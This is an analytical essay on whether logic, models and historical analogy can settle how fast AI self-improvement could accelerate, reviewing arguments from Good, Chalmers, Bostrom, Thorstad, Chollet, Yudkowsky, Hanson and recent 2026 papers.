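# How far argument can settle the speed of AI self-improvement

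## The claims about AI self-improvement and why they are hard to test

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems contributing to the research that produces better AI systems, whether or not humans still take part. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that it could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI capability rises faster and faster because each improvement helps produce the next. Sceptics reply that the process would run short of new ideas, computing power or data well before an explosion. For most of that time no machine could do research, so both sides had little to measure and argued from logic, analogy, economic history, mathematical models and expert judgement.

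### Good's paragraph

The classic argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is mostly about a theory of how the brain works, and the argument takes up a few sentences. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind.

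Good wrote "unquestionably" about the consequence of building such a machine, but called it only "more probable than not" that one would be built in the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). His certainty about the consequence seems at odds with his approach to statistics. Gizmodo, which calls the paragraph a "simple and elegant proof", also reports that he gave the existence of God a small positive probability instead of none, so that evidence could in principle change his mind.

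### Four claims

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to the same word. They are economists and AI evaluators who model the feedback from AI into AI research, and they complain that people often conflate the ideas involved. Their definitions help to pull apart four claims:

1. AI helps with AI research.
2. That help makes AI progress faster than it would otherwise be.
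3. The acceleration would sustain itself even if computing power and human labour stopped growing.
4. It would be fast enough, taking days, months or a few years, to outrun human response.

AI clearly helps with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues define a feedback loop as a system's outputs today becoming its inputs tomorrow. Most technologies arguably fit that definition, since even lathes make parts for lathes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gives minor examples from AI going back a decade, including learned methods for training neural networks in 2016 and an AI-designed algorithm for multiplying matrices in 2022.

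AI help with research may not speed it up much. Suppose a research project takes three months, with one spent writing code and two spent waiting for experiments to run. An AI that writes the code ten times faster cuts the project to 2.1 months, which makes it only about 1.4 times faster overall. The experiments are a bottleneck, meaning an input whose scarcity limits progress however plentiful the other inputs are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that growing AI participation in research does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement.

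Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger idea. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI systems being sufficient to accelerate progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute (the computing power used to train a model). Those inputs have been growing very fast. They cite estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, and that staff at the leading companies grew by a factor of two to three a year between 2023 and 2025. If AI progress speeds up while these inputs are growing, their growth may be the cause.

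Even full automation of research would not settle whether an intelligence explosion follows. Cunningham and colleagues use a separate term, "R&D automatability", for the point at which AI can make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. They read Good as inferring an explosion directly from that point. But research usually shows diminishing returns, meaning that each further improvement takes more effort than the last. If improvements become harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, progress slows even with no humans involved.

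Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for different claims, which obscures these distinctions. The AI company Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), uses it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet". Ord uses it for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. In the summer of 2026, recursive self-improvement had therefore begun by Ord's definition but had not happened by Anthropic's, although the two did not disagree about the facts. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, an intelligence explosion as the process, and a "singularity" as the hypothetical end state.

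### The shape of growth and the speed of takeoff

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. If capability doubles this year, it doubles again next year and the year after. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises. The first doubling might take a year, the next six months, and the next three months. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to two years, so the curve would reach infinity at a finite date.

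Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for that last case, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. This is far stricter than the ordinary meaning. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes in a literal infinity. The usual view is that a hyperbola might describe a substantial part of the growth in capabilities and then stop fitting, much as exponential growth describes an animal population until food runs short. The equations for a given feedback loop determine which curve it would follow.

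Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three speeds in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the chapter summary *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. These labels have never been standard. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades, so a three-month takeoff is moderate for Bostrom and fast for them. Whether a takeoff is "outrunning human response" also depends on which response is meant, since three months is plenty of time to switch off a data centre but very little to negotiate a treaty.

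Whether AI progress sustains its own acceleration is a separate question from how fast it goes. Suppose progress follows a hyperbola whose first doubling takes ten years, with each later doubling a tenth shorter than the one before. This self-sustaining acceleration reaches infinity on paper after a century, but the first ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold rise) take about 65 years, which is slow enough for governments to respond. Conversely, Ord points out that if AI gave research a one-time tenfold speedup, the world would get a decade of human-paced AI progress every year, with many of the same dangers. Refuting the hyperbola therefore leaves the worry about speed unanswered, and anyone who establishes self-sustaining acceleration still has to say how long it would take.

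### Why nobody could simply check

An intelligence explosion has no precedent. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the idea as having gone sixty years "Without Empirical Validation" and observes that no architecture has ever shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement. This seems accurate for the record up to 2025, but it is a weaker argument against Good than it sounds, because his claim is conditional. He said what would happen *if* an ultraintelligent machine existed, and none did in those sixty years. The record is therefore strong evidence against his guess that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century, but only weak evidence against his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

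There has been no earlier intelligence explosion, so forecasters have to compare the idea with something else, such as the Industrial Revolution or the history of computer chips. A reference class is the set of past cases that someone compares with a new case to estimate a probability. Nothing in the new case determines which set to choose.

Claims about self-improvement are also hard to test because the decisive stage comes last. When AI supplies a twentieth of the effort in AI research, doubling its contribution raises the total by 5%, but when it supplies nine-tenths, the same doubling raises the total by 90%. Early measurements therefore come from a period when even a potentially powerful loop has little effect. Ord argues that whether growth heads for infinity depends on how the loop behaves over its whole course, so local measurements can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out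 without strong assumptions about the form of that behaviour. He still counts them as limited evidence. He also warns that near the borderline between explosive and non-explosive growth, tiny differences decide the outcome, while the available measurements are rough and noisy.

Claims of acceleration are also hard to test because researchers do not agree on what quantity is accelerating. Some treat intelligence as a range of capabilities, while others, such as the AI researcher François Chollet, treat it as the efficiency with which a system learns new ones. Even an agreed ranking of systems from least to most intelligent would not show how far apart they are. Ord gives the example of chess, where computers have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of winning, so a steady gain of 400 Elo points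 per decade means that the odds multiply by ten every decade. The same progress can therefore be called linear or exponential, depending on the scale.

Economists often get around this by measuring efficiency, which does have a unit, such as the amount of computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Ord objects that this models an efficiency explosion, not an intelligence explosion. He grants that it may still work as a lower bound, since AI researchers could pursue greater intelligence at the same time.

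Where good data do exist, companies mostly keep them private. Anthropic says that public benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do, "can't reveal" how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes evidence from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues list what outsiders most lack:

- how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies
- how research budgets divide between people, data and the different uses of computing power
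- direct measures of how much models contribute to research, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces

They found almost no data on the share of research spending that goes on running AI models as research workers. They also sketch an experiment that would help, in which research teams would get randomised amounts of labour and computing power and their results would be compared. Only the companies could run it, and it would be expensive. Companies also choose what they publish, and they have commercial and political interests in how fast people think AI is advancing.

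Finally, one could wait and see, but the purpose of asking is to know in advance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that once the explosion is under way there will by default be no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error, so any preparation has to come beforehand. How much weight this deserves depends on the speed of takeoff, which is itself in dispute. Waiting for better evidence is a good plan if the change would take fifty years, but if it would take fifty days, the evidence that settles the question would arrive too late to use.

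### Proof, support and decision

Since nobody could run the test, the debate has relied on indirect support, and the participants have often wanted different things from it.

In a deductive proof, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Good claims something close to this when he writes "unquestionably". A single coherent counterexample is enough to refute such a proof, so diminishing returns matter to his argument even for a reader who expects them to be mild. Cunningham and colleagues don't need to show that the explosion would fizzle out, only that it could while Good's premises hold.

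An argument can give a claim probabilistic support, making it more likely without proving it. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. Evidence is any observation that is more or less likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives self-sustaining acceleration a prior of 10% and then sees AI capabilities doubling at ever shorter intervals. If she thinks this pattern is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, her probability should rise to 25%. If her prior were zero, no evidence could raise her probability. Most arguments in this debate can at best shift probabilities in this way, and people disagree about how much each one should shift them.

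Deciding whether to act is a separate question, because it depends on the consequences of acting or not acting as well as on probabilities. Households insure against fires they don't expect. Believing in an explosion also doesn't settle which action to take. Good opened his paper by writing that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", so for him the prospect was a reason to hurry. Ord thinks it might justify careful monitoring, limits on how much capability may increase per month, enforced pauses, or bans on some approaches. There is a separate dispute about how strong the case must be before anyone acts and who has to make it.

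### What had become measurable by late 2026

By late 2026 researchers could partly test three of the four claims by measurement. Records of who or what wrote a company's code, along with tests on research tasks, gave direct evidence of whether AI helps with AI research. Whether that help speeds up progress is harder to establish, because it requires a comparison with the research that would have happened without AI, but researchers had begun to study it using staff surveys, controlled studies and internal company data. Cunningham and colleagues derived a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that they could fill in with rough estimates, although they had almost no evidence for one of its terms, the amount of extra research effort that a more capable model provides.

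Takeoff speed still could not be determined. Ord makes the most practical suggestion, which is that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation time. This is the time it takes to get from one AI system to the improved system that it helps to build.

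## Deductive arguments for and against an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good inferred an explosion in a single step from the claim that a machine could design a better machine. The philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom later tried to supply the steps he left out, and several critics have tried to prove that an explosion is impossible. Most of these arguments are valid, meaning that their conclusions follow from their premises, or are easy to repair. But a valid argument can still have a false premise, and each of these has at least one premise that nobody can check by reasoning alone.

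### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion, and he attaches the proviso "absent defeaters" to each of them:

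1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore, AI++ will exist before too long.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so even a successful argument would not establish a takeoff of days or months.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Chalmers supports premise 1 by arguing that people will eventually be able to simulate a human brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it faster. He supports premise 2 by arguing that people will probably build AI by a method they can keep improving, such as machine learning. Biological reproduction is not such a method, because it produces human-level intelligence but getting better at it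 doesn't produce greater intelligence. Even the philosopher David Thorstad, a firm critic, grants for the sake of argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes the growth that premise 3 requires.

The words "absent defeaters" have also drawn complaints. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies about a talk by Chalmers, took them to mean "absent anything that may get in the way", which would make the conclusion nearly empty. Chalmers's published definition is narrower. A defeater is something that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they already have to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. He admits in a footnote that resource limits could fall on either side of the line. This ambiguity is awkward because many sceptics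 expect a shortage of computing power to hold AI research back. If such a shortage counts as a defeater, they can accept Chalmers's conclusion and still expect no explosion.

Chalmers's case for premise 3 makes Good's reasoning explicit. Take the first machine that is more intelligent than its creator, and call the difference in intelligence δ (delta). Suppose that every machine in the line creates another that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ. After enough steps, the line reaches AI++. The supposition depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. To conclude that this will happen "soon after", he adds the premise that the machines will run on hardware much faster than brains.

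### Gains that compound and gains that run out

If each machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, capability doubles within eight generations and grows without limit. It passes 100 times its starting level at the 49th generation and 1,000 times at the 73rd.

Now suppose the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on. After four generations, capability is about 1.20 times its starting level, and however many generations follow, it never rises above about 1.21. In both cases, every machine designs a better one. Good's premise is therefore compatible with both an explosion and a process that levels off after a gain of about 21%. We would need a further premise about returns to determine which would happen.

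The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised this objection against Chalmers, noting that a series of ever smaller increases can converge on a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answers that he had already excluded such a series by fixing δ as a minimum that every step must meet. He is right, so his argument is valid. But its premise that each machine will create a successor better by δ is false if gains keep halving, and logic cannot settle whether they do.

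Chalmers also repeats a parody he heard from a teacher at a discussion in Berkeley. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Since training teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone expects one, because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and human brains limit what training can achieve. Chalmers suggests a defender could argue that designing AI differs from teaching in these respects. That may well be true, but it would be a fact about AI design that someone would have to discover.

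Chalmers weakens the assumptions the argument needs. The proportionality thesis has to hold for only one class of systems, and only until superintelligence arrives. If superintelligence means a hundredfold increase in intelligence, 49 generations of 10% gains are enough. The argument also works without treating intelligence as a single quantity, provided that some capacity, perhaps programming ability, helps to produce more of itself and that other important abilities rise with it.

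This second condition could fail even if the first held. Ord points out that much recent AI progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and that performance may level off on tasks where it can't. An explosion in programming ability might then happen without similar gains in other abilities.

### The evidence from Turing

To support the claim that gains would hold up for 49 generations, Chalmers says that 10% increases in intelligence-related capacities would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to gains of more than 10% in the next generation. His one concrete example is the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Chalmers says that a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person would design nothing of importance.

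Thorstad objects that this is a single point on a curve. Sceptics can accept that the returns to talent were high at one moment in the history of computing while doubting that they stay high through a long process of self-improvement. In the worked example, someone who saw only the first generation would record the same 10% gain whether later gains held steady or halved. Turing also worked at the start of the field, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so his case is about the most favourable Chalmers could have picked.

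Thorstad also objects that Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they didn't design computers. Chalmers could reply that he only needs design ability, since his argument works for any capacity that amplifies itself. But then the example would have to show that a small advantage in design ability produced machines with much greater design ability. It isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that his advantage over an average person was small.

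These objections defeat the Turing example but don't show that the proportionality thesis is false. To argue that it is false, Thorstad relies on evidence that research usually gets harder as it proceeds, and on a demand that extraordinary claims meet a high standard of evidence.

Chalmers had already conceded much of this in 2012, when he wrote that he had no knockdown argument for the possibility of AI++ and that the prospects for a full explosion may depend largely on the proportionality thesis. He called it "a mild disappointment" that none of his commentators had focused on that thesis. His fallback is that speed and numbers could account for much of an explosion even if intelligence were close to its limit. A being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be far beyond us, even if its thoughts were no cleverer.

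This is a good answer to someone who thinks humans are near the ceiling of intelligence. To support an explosion, it also needs the premise that more researchers produce proportionately more research. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson assume something close to this in *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to sceptics including Thorstad. When they presented it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic objected that identical AI researchers would have the same blind spots, and doubted that five copies of ChatGPT would produce ideas five times as good.

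The response asked readers to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented researcher. A company that hires more and more engineers has to accept weaker candidates, while every copy of Ava is as good as the original and can retrain for different work. This argument seems fair for the first few dozen copies but weaker for the ten-thousandth. The response also conceded that proportional scaling is "not strictly speaking a conceptual truth", so whether it holds has to be measured.

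Thorstad attacks the claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's most promising argument is that a weaker version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. If they are right, much of the practical concern could remain even if Thorstad is right about the strong version.

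### How hard is the next improvement?

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* deals with returns directly. He writes, as *Superintelligence 6* sets it out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each further unit of improvement. These definitions make the equation nearly a truism, and it predicts nothing until someone specifies how the two quantities change.

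Bostrom assumes that an AI's own contribution to optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, though possibly quite slowly. To get an explosion, he makes the stronger assumption that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve by a further unit. Thorstad reports that, under this assumption, intelligence doubles at 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months.

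Those dates follow if human effort alone would double the system every 18 months and the AI begins by contributing as much effort as the humans do. Keeping these starting conditions and changing only the behaviour of recalcitrance gives very different futures:

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Time to double | Time to rise a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion | 7.5 months | just under 18 months |
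| Stays constant | 10.5 months | about 13 years |
| Rises in proportion | 15.4 months | about 2,100 years |

The three cases reach the first doubling within eight months of one another, but they differ by two thousand years at the thousandfold mark. The case of rising recalcitrance follows a suggestion in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) that growth ends up roughly linear if improvements get harder to find in step with intelligence.

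Bostrom argues that recalcitrance falls by appealing to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If capacity, with some help from better software, has doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, then each doubling added twice as much capacity as the one before for the same effort, so the effort per unit of capacity halved. The inference is valid, but Thorstad disputes both of its premises. He argues that effort was not constant, since by one economic estimate research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that intelligence did not double every time hardware did.

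Thorstad's point about effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than he thinks. He concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware gains has been increasing, which is true of the effort needed per doubling of capacity, but Bostrom uses the term for the effort needed per unit. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies capacity about three-million-fold, so if effort rose eighteenfold, the effort per added unit still fell by a factor of more than 150,000. This is somewhat slower than the fall Bostrom assumed, but if the pattern continued, capacity in his model would still reach infinity at a finite date.

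Thorstad's case depends on the claim that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. If intelligence had grown in proportion to transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he finds implausible. He also cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, and weather and oil-reserve prediction. The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look because the Elo scale is logarithmic, but this objection doesn't address the other examples.

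The choice of scale is a problem for both sides. Chalmers admits that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Some conclusions survive rescaling. Ord shows that if a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, so does its logarithm. But growth that is faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date can look ordinary on a logarithmic scale.

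Bostrom gives other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Engineers could quickly improve the first computer simulation of a human brain, an AI could absorb the Library of Congress, and hardware could keep improving. Thorstad finds these developments plausible but sees no reason to think they would take a system all the way to superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might be enough, or that AI might reach a level of general reasoning at which it could rapidly improve itself. Thorstad thinks these two suggestions restate the hope they are meant to support.

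A contributor to the reading-group discussion in *Superintelligence 6* similarly objects that gains from unused hardware or unread text are one-off. The case for a fast takeoff would then depend on a huge increase in effort. One-off gains could still matter a great deal if large, but they add up to a finite total, like the shrinking gains in the worked example.

### Attempts to prove that an explosion is impossible

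In 2017 François Chollet published the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the intelligence explosion hypothesis, answered it passage by passage the same year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded. Chollet's claim is hard to prove because he has to rule out every route to an explosion.

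Chollet's most deductive argument uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. He infers that general intelligence doesn't exist, only intelligence specialised for particular problems. Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but denies that it matters, because "all possible problems" includes worlds unlike ours, such as those in which a coin that has landed heads a thousand times in a row is still equally likely to land heads or tails next.

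In the actual world, patterns tend to continue, and some methods can exploit many more patterns than others. A rule that always predicts heads with 73% probability suits only a coin with that bias, while a rule that estimates the frequency from past tosses suits any biased coin. A person can also notice that heads and tails are alternating. The theorem doesn't rule out a machine that is more general than a person in the same way.

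Chollet also argues that people with exceptional IQs don't have exceptional power over their circumstances, so a superhuman brain wouldn't either. Yudkowsky objects that the same reasoning would show that humans can't reach the Moon, since the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets. All human brains share nearly the same design, so the differences between people are weak evidence about what another design could do.

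Chollet argues that no AI could develop an AI greater than itself, because civilisation, not any individual, does the inventing. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything humans had learned about the game. AlphaGo Zero refutes the general claim that no single system can go far beyond what a civilisation has achieved, but it is much weaker evidence about AI research. Go has fixed rules, and a program can determine who won a game with very little computation, whereas testing an idea in AI may take weeks of computing.

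Finally, Chollet says that self-improving systems are everywhere, including military empires, personal investments and robots that build better robots, and that bottlenecks keep their progress linear or S-shaped. He even says that no complex real-world system grows exponentially. Yudkowsky answers that world GDP has done so. That counterexample refutes a claim about every system, but exponential economic growth is not an intelligence explosion and doesn't show that AI would produce one.

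With the universal claims set aside, the remaining disagreement is about facts. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that science has recently progressed at a linear rate, but he blames human bureaucracies and doesn't expect a unified machine to have the same problem. He guesses that making AI researchers think a thousand times faster might speed up progress fiftyfold. Chollet holds that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had measured whether they were. Another of Chollet's premises, that existing AI was "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", was reasonable in 2017 but became false within a few years as language models learned to write, translate and program. Yudkowsky says he is only judging Chollet's arguments, not making the full case for an explosion.

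### Limits on learning without outside help

Benthall attempts a narrower disproof. Becoming more intelligent, he argues, must involve becoming better at prediction, so if prediction resists self-improvement, intelligence does too. He models the predictor as a Bayesian agent, which revises its priors as data come in. Such an agent could improve in four ways:

- It could calculate more accurately, but no calculation is better than a perfect one.
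- It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could have a better prior, but it has no intelligent way to choose one without data.
- It could get better data, which requires interaction with the world.

Benthall concludes that changes to a system's own algorithms won't produce an explosion. But we can know that improvement has a ceiling without knowing how high it is. Yudkowsky uses the phrase "bounded, therefore harmless" for the mistake of assuming that a limit makes something safe. A supernova, for example, isn't infinitely hot, but it is still too hot to survive. Benthall doesn't estimate how far real systems are from perfect accuracy or maximum speed, and he lists the difficulty of getting better data as "unknown". Although his paper's subtitle presents it as a refutation of Bostrom, he admits in the text that the argument is not decisive.

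*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) replaces Benthall's ideal agent with a language model trained only to reproduce its predecessor's outputs. If the training works perfectly, the new model is the same as the old one, and if it doesn't, the new model is different but nothing makes the change an improvement. The argument is sound for models trained this way. Self-improvement needs a test of what counts as better, and that test has to be independent of the model's own evaluation.

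The test doesn't need to come from a human, however, because an AI can get outside correction by running experiments or submitting proofs to a proof checker. Zenil and colleagues accept this, and call their thesis "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem". They also say that leading developers now combine language models with symbolic methods, which makes the resulting systems better, though still limited, candidates for the kind of model-building that improvement needs. Whether the argument applies to a given company's AI therefore depends on how that company builds and trains it.

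A self-improving system may need only a little outside information. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes "recursively self-improving" from "unboundedly self-improving" and describes Zenil's result as requiring an "unvanishing stream of external signal" unless the system also builds explicit models. Zenil and colleagues now reject that requirement as too strong.

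In their simple model, outside data removes a fraction of the remaining error in each generation. If the fractions are a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the error shrinks towards zero. If they are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, the error levels off at half its original size. The supply of outside data dwindles to nothing in both cases, so the outcome depends on how fast it dwindles.

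### What deduction leaves to measure

Logic alone is enough to reject Good's "unquestionably" and Chollet's "impossibility". It also narrows the remaining disagreement to how the gain from each generation of AI compares with the gain from the one before. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for self-improving AI, similarly warns that gains in a system's ability to make improvements over a few generations don't imply sustained acceleration. It calls for researchers to study those gains together with the time and resources each generation takes and whether progress carries over to other domains.

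A short run of results may not be enough to show whether capability will level off. Suppose researchers observe a gain of 10% in the first generation and 5% in the second. If the gains keep halving, capability levels off at about 1.21 times its starting level. If each gain is instead 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%), capability has no upper limit, but it takes more than 600 generations to double. The two patterns are identical for the first two generations and differ by less than one percentage point at the third.

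## Analogies and the choice of comparison cases

The early results of a process often fit several patterns, so forecasters also look at how other processes turned out. People have compared self-improving AI with the Industrial Revolution, the progress of computer chips, the evolution of the human brain and the origin of life. These comparisons suggest very different futures. In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued for weeks about which comparisons to trust, mostly in posts on a blog they shared. According to LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, they debated again live in 2011, and the posts were collected in a book in 2013.

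Hanson and Yudkowsky called the event in dispute "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores the predictions they made in their debate, quotes Yudkowsky's definition of it as a local rise in capability, within "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", to a level far above anything else. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) agree that machine intelligence will more likely than not arrive within a century. But Hanson put at less than 1% the chance that a single hand-coded AI would jump from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10%.

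Hanson thought that an economy run by human-level machines might double every month or faster, which would leave governments little time to respond. But he doubted that one project could pull far ahead of everyone else.

### Hanson's growth jumps

Hanson's comparison cases come from economic history. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years. He found long stretches of steady exponential growth, separated by rare jumps to a much faster rate. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), which he also wrote, gives round figures:

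| Era | Time to double | Speed-up at the start of the era | Doublings by 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | over 100 times | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times | 10 |

The first jump is the arrival of humans. For the period before that, Hanson tracks the brain size of the largest-brained animals, which doubled about every 34 million years.

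He concludes that if the next jump is like the last two, the world economy will double every week to month. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 actually gives about three weeks and three months. His shorter figures fit the 6.3-year doubling time he estimated in his 1998 paper for industry after its slow transition.

Hanson's forecast also depends on which curve he fits. One curve in the 1998 paper combines four periods of growth, misses the data by 1.8% on average, and gives a next doubling time of between 18 days and four years. The other combines three periods, misses by 1.7%, and gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson prefers the second and calls its estimate "remarkably precise", but it is precise because three past jumps happen to be similar in size. His data for the period before 10,000 BC come from just two population estimates.

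Hanson doesn't rely heavily on the pattern. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if it broke, Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that it would not continue roughly as before.

He relies much more on a rule about method. Everyone who reasons about a new event has to ignore some details and attend to others, and he calls each way of doing this an abstraction. An abstraction's usefulness depends on its purpose. A hammer and a mask may have similar colours and textures, which matters for decorating a wall but not for estimating the weight of a toolbox. His rule is to use abstractions that researchers have already tested on related problems, since nobody can check one against an event that hasn't happened. In a line that Yudkowsky later quoted, he wrote that "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." He thinks the tested abstractions for AI come mostly from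 the economics of growth, where thousands of researchers have studied what makes large systems more capable.

One of Hanson's examples is closer to self-improving AI than farming is. In 1962 the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite what looks like an ideal start for self-reinforcing productivity growth, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation is that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asks why a small AI project should do any better.

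### Yudkowsky's comparison with life and brains

Yudkowsky called the comparison with Engelbart "flabbergasting". Engelbart's tools helped people work but did not change their brains. Yudkowsky thinks nearly all of history has this structure. For example, natural selection improved cats without being improved by them, and science has not redesigned the human brains that invented it. Inventions only occasionally change the process that produces them, as sex did for evolution and writing did for human thought. An AI that could rewrite its own design would change that process all the time.

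He therefore compares self-improving AI with the first molecule that copied itself. For nine billion years before that, a star's brightness had no effect on how the next star formed. Once copying began, small errors in the copies allowed successful designs to build on earlier ones, eventually producing animals such as squirrels that no one could have predicted from the earlier record. His other main case is the arrival of human brains, because people can design in an afternoon what natural selection would need millions of years to produce.

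Yudkowsky uses these cases to show how large such a change can be, without estimating a growth rate from them. He bases the forecast itself on causal reasoning, and uses the death of Socrates to explain how this differs from reasoning from past cases. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people. Or we can predict it from what the poison does to nerves and muscles, even if we have never seen anyone drink it. The second kind of prediction can cover new events, as long as they consist of familiar parts. He accepts that it gives only rough answers about AI. He might be able to conclude that progress should speed up, but not that the doubling time should halve.

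In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) supports this with an argument from economics. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that the observed trade-off between inflation and unemployment depended on how the central bank behaved, so it shifted when the bank tried to exploit it. Moore's law similarly depends on engineers who think at human speed. To a mind running a million times faster, about 21 hours would feel as long as the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing. Yudkowsky asks whether such minds would still take 18 months to produce the next generation of chips.

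It seems right that a trend humans produce is a poor guide to what happens when something much faster takes over from them. But we can't infer from this how much faster progress would be, because chip factories and experiments would still run at their own speed.

Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's account against history. He reasoned that if changes to the process of improvement matter most, the arrival of humans should have raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did, and writing and science should coincide with the largest later jumps. In his data, the jumps for humans, farming and industry are of similar size. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve crops.

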